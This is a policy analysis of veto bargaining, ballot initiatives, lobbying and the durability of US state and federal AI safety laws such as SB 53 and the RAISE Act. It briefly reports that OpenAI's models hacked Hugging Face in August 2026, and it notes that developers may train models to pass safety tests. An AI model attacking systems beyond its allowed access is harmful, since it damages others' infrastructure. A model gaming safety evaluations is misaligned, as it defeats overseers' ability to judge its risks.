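In Connecticut, Governor Lamont seems to have preferred no law to the bills proposed in 2024 and 2025. The model predicts that legislators will not bother to pass a bill in that situation. In both years the Senate passed one anyway, and the House speaker declined to hold a vote. The model treats the legislature as a single player, so it does not account for legislators with different aims.

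A single scale of strictness is also too simple for these bills, because a revision can make a bill stricter for one company while exempting another. Newsom objected to both what SB 1047 regulated and how much it demanded, and Hochul's office kept some of the RAISE Act's duties but exempted companies with little revenue.

The model also treats each side's preferences as fixed. In August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom changed his position over the same summer. The attack changed both positions more than another round of bargaining would have.

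Legislators sometimes provoke a veto to influence voters. In Tim Groseclose and McCarty's "blame game" model, they deliberately send a president an unacceptable bill to make the president look extreme. Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall after vetoes, as the model predicts. The model suits cases where opposing parties control the legislature and the executive. It fits the vetoes in California and New York less well, because Democratic legislators there would have been embarrassing a governor of their own party.

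Governors also veto bills from legislatures controlled by their own party. Colorado and California had the highest veto rates, as a share of all bills introduced, in the 2025 and 2026 sessions, according to a tally by the government relations firm MultiState. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states. MultiState also noted that six of the ten states with the highest rates had one-party governments, but most states do, so this is weak evidence that one-party states veto more.

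### How often do governors win?

The broadest evidence comes from Kousser and Phillips's *The Power of American Governors* (2012), which followed 1,088 proposals that governors in 28 states made in their annual speeches to legislators. Legislatures passed 41% of them and a compromise version of another 18%. Governors did better on the total size of the budget, where each dollar of change they proposed produced about 70 cents of change in the final deal.

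Kousser and Phillips attribute the difference to what happens if the two sides fail to agree. A state has to pass a budget, so legislators must negotiate. But they can ignore a governor's request for a new policy, in which case the old policy continues.

These figures probably understate a governor's power over an AI safety bill, so the 41% success rate is not an estimate of how often Newsom or Hochul would get their way. In most of the AI disputes, legislators wanted a new law and the governor was willing to go without one. This gave the governor the advantage that legislators usually have when a governor proposes a policy.

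New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that passed in 2025 and negotiated amendments to 88 others, so she blocked or changed 27% of them. New York Focus reported that she blamed about half of the vetoes on a lack of money. In the 27% figure, a minor correction counts the same as a complete rewrite.

The number of votes needed for an override also seems to affect what legislatures pass. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan, 2016) compared governors' budget requests with the appropriations that legislatures enacted for fiscal years 1987 to 2011. Appropriations were closer to the requests in states where overrides required more votes. *Gubernatorial Veto Powers and the Size of Legislative Coalitions*, by the same authors, found that bills passed with larger majorities in those states, which suggests that sponsors may collect extra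 votes to protect against a veto.

A veto-proof majority gives a bill little protection if legislators will not override a veto. Bragg and Mellins reported in 2024 that New York Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three sessions without overriding a governor. Richard Gottfried, who served in the Assembly for 52 years, called an override "the nuclear option" and said governors always had "bigger bombs". By June 2025 Democrats had lost their two-thirds majority in the Senate, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025), so overriding a veto of the RAISE Act would have required Republican votes.

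Cameron tested several predictions about presidential veto threats using records from Harry Truman to Bill Clinton. Cameron and McCarty report that the evidence strongly supported these predictions, including that Congress makes larger concessions after a threat. Most of this work, however, concerns presidents facing a hostile Congress.

### Talking to the governor's staff before the vote

The simplest way for a sponsor to avoid a veto is to ask what the governor will sign. Wiener did this with SB 53, and Senator Maroney did it in Connecticut in 2026. A sponsor who asks may have to give up something the governor would have accepted, but is less likely to lose the whole bill.

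In New York, Hoylman-Sigal told Bragg and Mellins that legislators and Governor Hochul's office had "very little" discussion of bills during the session. Hochul has said she wants more. Gottfried's explanation for the limited discussion was that legislators consider thousands of bills, and the governor's staff could waste their time negotiating over ones that never pass.

Late negotiations have also changed whom businesses lobby. Republicans controlled New York's Senate for most of the 50 years before 2019 and stopped many bills that businesses disliked. After Democrats won control of the Senate, business groups turned to the governor instead. A company that expects the governor to demand amendments can save its best arguments until after the vote, when it has to persuade far fewer people.

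### Copying a law or offering a choice

Copying text that another governor has signed helps sponsors answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws, but it can limit how far a bill goes, as it did with the RAISE Act. Judith Enck, a former environmental adviser to two New York governors, similarly feared that other states would copy the compromise in a pesticide law that Hochul had softened, because the law was the first of its kind.

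Legislators can also send the governor more than one bill on a subject. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that offering a range of options can be the best strategy for a proposer who fears a veto. Something similar happened in October 2025, when Newsom had two bills on children and chatbots and signed the milder one.

Giving a governor a choice of bills protects sponsors from getting nothing, but they can lose the stronger law. In the earlier example, a governor who prefers 4 would sign a bill at 8 if it were the only one, but would choose a bill at 4 if legislators sent both. Newsom could have signed both chatbot bills, so he was less restricted than the governor in the model. Still, signing SB 243 allowed him to veto AB 1064 without leaving the subject unregulated.

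### When to send the bill

New York law lets the legislature decide when to send the governor a bill, but Hochul's office has asked to receive sensitive ones in December. Hoylman-Sigal said this allows a governor to let time run out and avoid scrutiny around the holidays.

Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group suggested that legislators could resist this by passing an important bill in January or February and delivering it immediately. The governor's ten days would then run out while legislators were still in session and could attempt an override.

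Both chambers of New York's legislature had passed a bill on AI accuracy warnings by March 9, 2026. If the legislature had delivered it then, Governor Hochul would have had to veto it that month or let it become law. She vetoed it in November, so legislators must have held it for months, giving up most of the advantage of passing it early.

### Who writes to the governor

A governor can learn from public letters how much support or anger to expect. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows mathematically that legislators can gain by producing information that might persuade the executive, provided the two sides are likely to disagree enough. A letter can persuade a governor in this way only if it contains information the governor did not already have.

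A trade association's request for a veto is usually weak evidence, because the association would probably have sent one whatever the bill's final wording. Letters from people who might have been expected to take the other side are more informative. Newsom learned more about the politics of SB 1047 when Democratic members of Congress opposed it, and more about its likely burden when Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He still vetoed the bill, so even a surprising letter of this kind may not prevent a veto.

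### California's ballot initiative on children and AI

In California and 19 other states, citizens can propose a law and put it directly to voters. A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed an initiative that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the bill, filed a rival measure that largely reflected existing law. Each measure included a provision that if voters approved both, the one with more votes would prevail.

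An initiative changes the bargaining because a veto no longer guarantees that the law stays the same. If voters were certain to approve a measure at 7, the governor who prefers 3 would sign any bill up to 7 that persuaded the measure's sponsors to withdraw it. If voters were instead certain to approve an industry measure at 2, the governor would reject any bill above 4, because 2 is only one point from the governor's ideal. OpenAI's measure could therefore have weakened the legislature's position even if few people had noticed it.

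On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the act would require companies to estimate users' ages, ban advertising targeted at children and require independent audits. Common Sense Media gave up a provision in its own measure that would have let individuals sue. The state attorney general would enforce the merged version instead.

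The measure would have amended the state constitution, so it needed 874,641 valid signatures, according to CalMatters. Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243, objected that it would be hard to revise. This is a serious problem for rules about a technology that changes every few months. If an ordinary statute becomes outdated, legislators can amend it without another statewide campaign.

Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, openly used the initiative to pressure legislators, telling reporters that passing similar legislation quickly "would save us a lot of money". LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that two other groups, which work on technology policy in California, criticized the deal and said it would shield companies from accountability.

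By February 12, OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the measure, according to a joint statement by Encode AI and the children's group Fairplay (2026). In March, a coalition that included EPIC (2026) asked the company to withdraw it completely, arguing that it limited families' ability to sue. Later that month, Common Sense Media backed a new bill by Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks.

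Newsom signed the resulting bill, known as Adam's Law, on September 10. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had coached him. The law requires age verification, parental controls and crisis support. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm or emotional dependence.

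*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in negotiations over the bill. Anthropic avoided the bill's requirements because it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI supported the final version, a year after arguing against separate state AI laws.

The initiative never reached voters, so it did not bypass Newsom. It may have helped produce a law he would sign, but he had already promised to work on another children's bill, and lawsuits over teenagers' deaths were putting pressure on OpenAI. California's politicians and interest groups often use initiatives as bargaining leverage. In June 2026, Democrats were making deals to remove several unrelated measures from the November ballot, according to LAist's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026).

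### How much money went to executives?

AI companies and their critics have spent heavily on politics, but most published figures cover elections or lobbying in general. Only one sum in the table clearly went to a governor's campaign.

| Money | Amount | Purpose | Did it go to an executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, raised in 2025 | $125 million | Election spending by a group opposed to most state AI laws | Not directly |
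| Anthropic to Public First Action, February 2026 | $20 million | Support for candidates who favor AI safeguards | Not directly |
| American Innovators Network, 2025 | Over $300,000 | Opposing AI regulation in New York | No breakdown |
| Industry campaign against AB 1064, 2025 | "Multimillion-dollar" | Lobbying and publicity in California | No breakdown |
| Fundraiser held by Bores, 2025 | $250,000 | Hochul's campaign | Yes |

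Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave Leading the Future tens of millions of dollars, according to Forlini. The group's fundraising total already includes that money. As a super PAC, it can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates for federal office. Its advertisements against Bores may still have worried Hochul.

The figure for AB 1064 is less reliable than the others. It comes from *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a statement by Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, and it does not separate spending aimed at Newsom from spending aimed at legislators.

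Lobbying disclosures would not fully answer the question. California requires companies to list the bills and state offices they lobbied, but the reports do not divide total spending between the governor and the legislature. An inexpensive meeting with the governor's staff might also matter more than months of advertising. The only clear payment to a governor's campaign came from a fundraiser that the RAISE Act's sponsor held, and Hochul still demanded that he accept a weaker law.

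## Which AI rules outlast the executive who approved them

By December 2026, only one major American rule on frontier AI, President Biden's executive order, had passed to a new executive who opposed it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden signed it. No state AI law had yet passed to a governor who opposed it, but legislators rewrote two of them while the governors who had signed them were still in office. New York replaced the RAISE Act's first text after 98 days, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law before anyone had to comply with it.

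### The record in days

The last column counts the days from approval to the rule's end, or to December 5, 2026 if the rule still stands.

| Rule | Instrument | Approved | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | October 30, 2023 | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | 448 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Statute | May 17, 2024 | SB 26-189 replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect | 727 |
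| Commerce Department's reporting rule | Agency rule | Never; proposed in September 2024 | The department did not finish it | 0 |
| California SB 53 | Statute | September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 432 so far |
| Trump's order on state AI laws | Executive order | December 11, 2025 | In force | 359 so far |
| RAISE Act, first text | Statute | December 19, 2025 | An amending act replaced it on March 27, 2026, after eight days in force | 98 |
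| RAISE Act, final text | Statute | March 27, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | 253 so far |
| California's driverless truck rules | Agency rule | April 28, 2026 | In place | 221 so far |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Statute | May 14, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | 205 so far |
| Trump's order on testing models | Executive order | June 2, 2026 | In force | 186 so far |
| White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary agreement | September 29, 2026 | In place, with no penalty for breaking it | 67 so far |

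Colorado's first law lasted longer than Biden's order, but no company ever had to comply with it, while the order had developers reporting to the government within about three months. The day counts also make the surviving rules look more durable than they have proved, because the executives who approved them are still in office. SB 53 will reach 448 days on December 21, two weeks before Governor Newsom leaves office.

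### How often presidents undo earlier orders

Executive orders are more durable than many people assume. Presidents later changed half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, according to *Between Two Fires*, a study of what restrains presidents from changing policy alone. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders falling into more than one group. Many of the revocations only cleared out old orders. In 1986, for instance, Ronald Reagan revoked at once more than 300 orders that the White House called obsolete or inactive.

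Presidents are more likely to revoke a disputed order from the other party than these averages suggest. In his first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders and amended eight. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009 and amended four, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017 and amended two. By January 2025, presidents had revoked a third of Trump's first-term orders, a share that older orders took decades to reach.

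*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) studied the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Orders tended to last longer if they rested on strong statutory authority, if the sitting president was politically close to the one who issued them, or if different parties controlled the White House and Congress when they were issued. A president who expects a fight with Congress may write a more moderate order, which gives a successor less to object to.

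Biden issued his AI order while Republicans controlled the House, so on that last point it should have been more likely than most to last. One case can't disprove a statistical pattern, but the change of party clearly mattered more here. *Between Two Fires* also found that presidents alter fewer orders when they are unpopular or face an opposing or united Congress. Trump had Republican majorities in both chambers in January 2025, so he had little reason to fear retaliation from Congress.

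### Why some orders survive anyway

Orders may look fragile partly because of who asks for them. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* models this as a two-stage contest between interest groups. In the first stage, a group that wants a new policy faces a friendly president and an unfriendly Congress. A strong group can push Congress into passing a statute, but a weak one has to settle for an order, which can move policy only a limited distance.

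In the second stage, the group faces an opposing president and Congress. A strong group can defend its statute, but a weak group loses its order. Because statutes tend to have stronger supporters, they would outlast orders even if both were equally easy to repeal.

The exception is an order that makes its supporters stronger. Obama's Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that state law allowed, and those businesses grew. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the instructions in January 2018, but two years later federal enforcement had not clearly resumed. By contrast, presidents since Reagan have repeatedly canceled and restored a ban on aid to foreign groups that provide or promote abortion, because neither side gained enough from the policy to stop the next reversal.

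Biden's reporting program was closer to the abortion case. A few developers sent information to the Commerce Department, and no business depended on the program. California's 2026 laws on auditors and independent verification organizations could work differently, because certified verifiers will have customers, staff and a reason to lobby for the system. The verifiers might also defend expensive checks that don't work. Foster warns that a policy may persist because interest groups use their new resources to get around public opinion.

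### Statutes are hard to repeal but easy to amend

*Undoing Past Policies*, by Ragusa and Nate Birkhead, sorted 60 years of bills in Congress into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win votes, but a repeal only restores the earlier policy. Groups that benefit from a law defend it, and the party that passed it does not want to give its rivals a victory. Repeals are most likely in a law's first ten years, and all the state AI laws are still within that period.

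AI safety laws also lack one of the usual protections against repeal, which is support from companies that profit from the law. Ragusa expected federal subsidies for chip factories to survive partly because companies such as Intel would lose billions of dollars without them. A safety law puts its costs on a few rich companies and spreads its benefits across a public that may never notice the accidents it prevents.

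Ragusa found that repeals in Congress came mostly from united parties that had just regained power after a long absence. Colorado's repeal doesn't fit this pattern, since the same party controlled the state throughout and the original sponsor helped write the replacement. The repealed law had not taken effect, so nobody had yet benefited from it.

Amendment is a more common danger than repeal. *The Amended Statute* (Cross, 2025) counts nearly half a million amendments to federal statutes since the country's founding, with more than 8,000 now added each year. A small amendment can remove most of a law's force. In 2017, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, but they cut its penalty for going without health insurance to zero. Legislators could also cut the fines in SB 53 to zero and leave the rest of the law in place.

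Researchers disagree somewhat about which laws last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major laws lasted better when a strong, unified coalition had written them than when a diverse one had. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation covering all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, found that deliberation and real compromise made provisions last. The findings are compatible if the majority wants to keep the compromise.

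The dissertation also found that provisions lasted longer if legislators had voted on them before the last moments of a session. That is a bad sign for SB 53, which followed a year of study but passed in the session's final days after late concessions, and for the RAISE Act, whose final terms came out of about ten days of private bargaining. But both findings concern Congress, and state legislatures may behave differently.

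### Four ways to lose a rule

A successor can revoke an executive order with just a signature. Voluntary agreements are even weaker, since a company can abandon one at any time. Agency rules are harder to undo because the agency usually has to repeat the public process that produced the rule and give good reasons for withdrawing it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not justified the repeal.

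A recent federal rule has less protection because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel it by simple majorities if the president agrees. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule in Biden's last months, Trump and the new Republican Congress could have canceled it this way.

A statute with a late start date, such as Colorado's first law, risks being amended before it takes effect. New York's governor signed that state's bill on the condition that it be amended. Once the replacement laws in both states take effect in January, anyone who wants to weaken them will be changing rules that companies already follow.

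Officials can also decline to enforce a statute that is still on the books, as happened with the federal ban on cannabis. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both depend on the state attorney general to seek most penalties, so an attorney general who opposed either law could weaken it by never suing. Letting injured people sue would reduce that risk, but it would also lead to more litigation and stronger industry opposition. Agency rules can go unenforced in the same way. In Colorado, a court order currently prevents enforcement of the state's law. Governor Polis and Attorney General Weiser leave office in January, so a new attorney general will decide how strictly to apply it.

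Preemption threatens only state law, including rules that state agencies write. Congress could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with one statute, and states can't prevent this through careful drafting. But Congress has less reason to displace a law that companies already comply with in several states.

### Design choices that may help

New York's power to make rules under the RAISE Act spares legislators from bargaining with the governor again over every change, but it could also let a hostile governor's appointees loosen the requirements. A legislature can limit that risk by writing minimum duties into the statute and letting the agency add to them but not weaken them. SB 1047 used a version of this approach, letting an agency change the computing threshold but not lower the cost threshold.

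Dedicated funding protects an office from budget cuts. Large developers will pay for New York's office, so a governor would find it harder to cut its funding quietly. By contrast, SB 53 left CalCompute, the public computing cluster, unfunded. Johnson reported that Governor-elect Becerra supported funding it during his campaign. Even so, it will depend on each year's budget unless legislators adopt the proposed surcharge on verifiers' fees.

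An early start date shortens the period in which opponents can undo a law before anyone has used it. SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it, while legislators were on their autumn recess. That schedule was practical because the law mostly required companies to publish and report information. Three months would be too short to set up an audit system. A law could start its reporting duties immediately and phase in audits later, as an earlier version of SB 53 would have done.

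A fixed threshold can make a law obsolete even if nobody attacks it. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, including some whose models are far behind the leaders. Changing the threshold requires a new bill, which gives lobbyists and the governor another chance to weaken the rest of the law. Legislators could let an agency change the number, but the agency would still answer to the governor, so the law should also state the threshold's purpose, such as covering the most capable models on the market.

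### Should AI rules be easy to change?

There is a serious case against making any of these rules permanent. A test that catches dangerous models in 2026 may be useless by 2028, because models have changed or developers have learned to train them to pass it. Ragusa notes that unrepealed laws accumulate in layers, leaving policy complex and inefficient. Durable rules can also reduce accountability, since voters who elect a new president or governor expect that person to be able to change course.

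These are good reasons to make the details of AI rules adjustable, but weaker reasons to let the underlying duties lapse. Incident reports, for instance, are most useful when officials can compare them over many years.

An expiry date is the most obvious way to force a review, but it would also favor whichever side wants less regulation. In Cameron and McCarty's model, laws are placed on a scale of strictness, where 0 means no law. Suppose a state has a law at 6, legislators would like one at 8, and a new governor wants one at 1. If the law is permanent, legislators can refuse to weaken it, and it stays at 6. If it expires, the state returns to 0, and the governor will sign nothing stricter than 2. A required review with no expiry date avoids this problem. The yearly recommendations for updating SB 53 work in a similar way.

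### California under Becerra

California will soon be the first test of whether a frontier AI law and related orders survive a change of governor. It should be an easy test, because Becerra says he wants stricter rules. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported in September that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies. His promise to move quickly on legislation in January came only after he had won the election, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Becerra would find it awkward to veto safety standards and a shutdown power after publicly asking for them, but he could still demand weaker versions.

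On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week, which would let agencies prepare to carry out AI laws that the legislature has not yet passed. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that four lawmakers, whom Newsom did not name, had drafted bills based on the November recommendations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the "pacing" of AI development, and Senator McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

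Becerra could revoke Newsom's orders on his first day. The laws on verifiers and auditors would remain, but agencies could lose Newsom's deadlines for carrying them out. Becerra wants much the same policy, so he is more likely to keep the orders or replace them with his own. Agency staff who start drafting standards in December will still be in their jobs in January.

Timing matters more for the new bills. California laws passed in a regular session normally take effect the following January, so a bill Becerra signed in 2027 would usually take effect in 2028, leaving companies months to seek changes. Newsom would prefer a special session, which could let the laws take effect sooner. Wolffe reported that Becerra was more likely than Newsom to call it, because the new legislature is not sworn in until December 7.

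### A Democratic Congress and Trump's veto

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but they will need Republican votes to override a Trump veto. They had won 258 House seats by November 22, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* (2026). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 53 Senate seats, including two independents, in an early count on election night, with some races still undecided. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

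| Chamber | Votes to override | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 290 of 435 | At least 258 | At most 32 |
| Senate | 67 of 100 | At least 53 | At most 14 |

An override would be harder in the Senate than in the House. With 53 Democratic seats, it would need about 30% of Senate Republicans, compared with about 18% of House Republicans. Each additional Democratic seat would reduce the number of Republicans needed by one. Most bills also need 60 senators to end debate, so Democrats would need up to seven Republicans just to get an AI bill to Trump's desk.

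More Republicans defied Trump over the 2020 defense bill, but Congress passes a defense bill every year, and new duties on AI companies would not have that advantage. Democrats could attach AI rules to the next defense bill to make a veto politically riskier. Republicans who disliked the rules might then oppose the whole bill or insist on removing them before the final vote.

The Senate's 2025 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws is also weak evidence that Congress would override a veto. The vote showed that Republican senators would leave state laws alone, but many of them might still refuse to create federal ones over their own president's objection.

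A bill that Trump would sign is more plausible. Democrats could propose making the promises in his September accord with AI companies binding, and Trump would probably ask for preemption of state laws in return. Democrats don't have to accept a weak deal, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force if talks fail. Trump can veto any bill he considers too strict. Unless both sides find terms they prefer to the existing state laws, those laws are likely to survive 2027 without federal preemption.

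Congress would need the same two-thirds vote in each chamber to cancel Trump's AI orders by statute over his veto. It can also put political pressure on him through committee hearings and, in the Senate, by rejecting his nominees. Unless that pressure works, the orders will probably stand until January 20, 2029, when the next president can revoke them as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.
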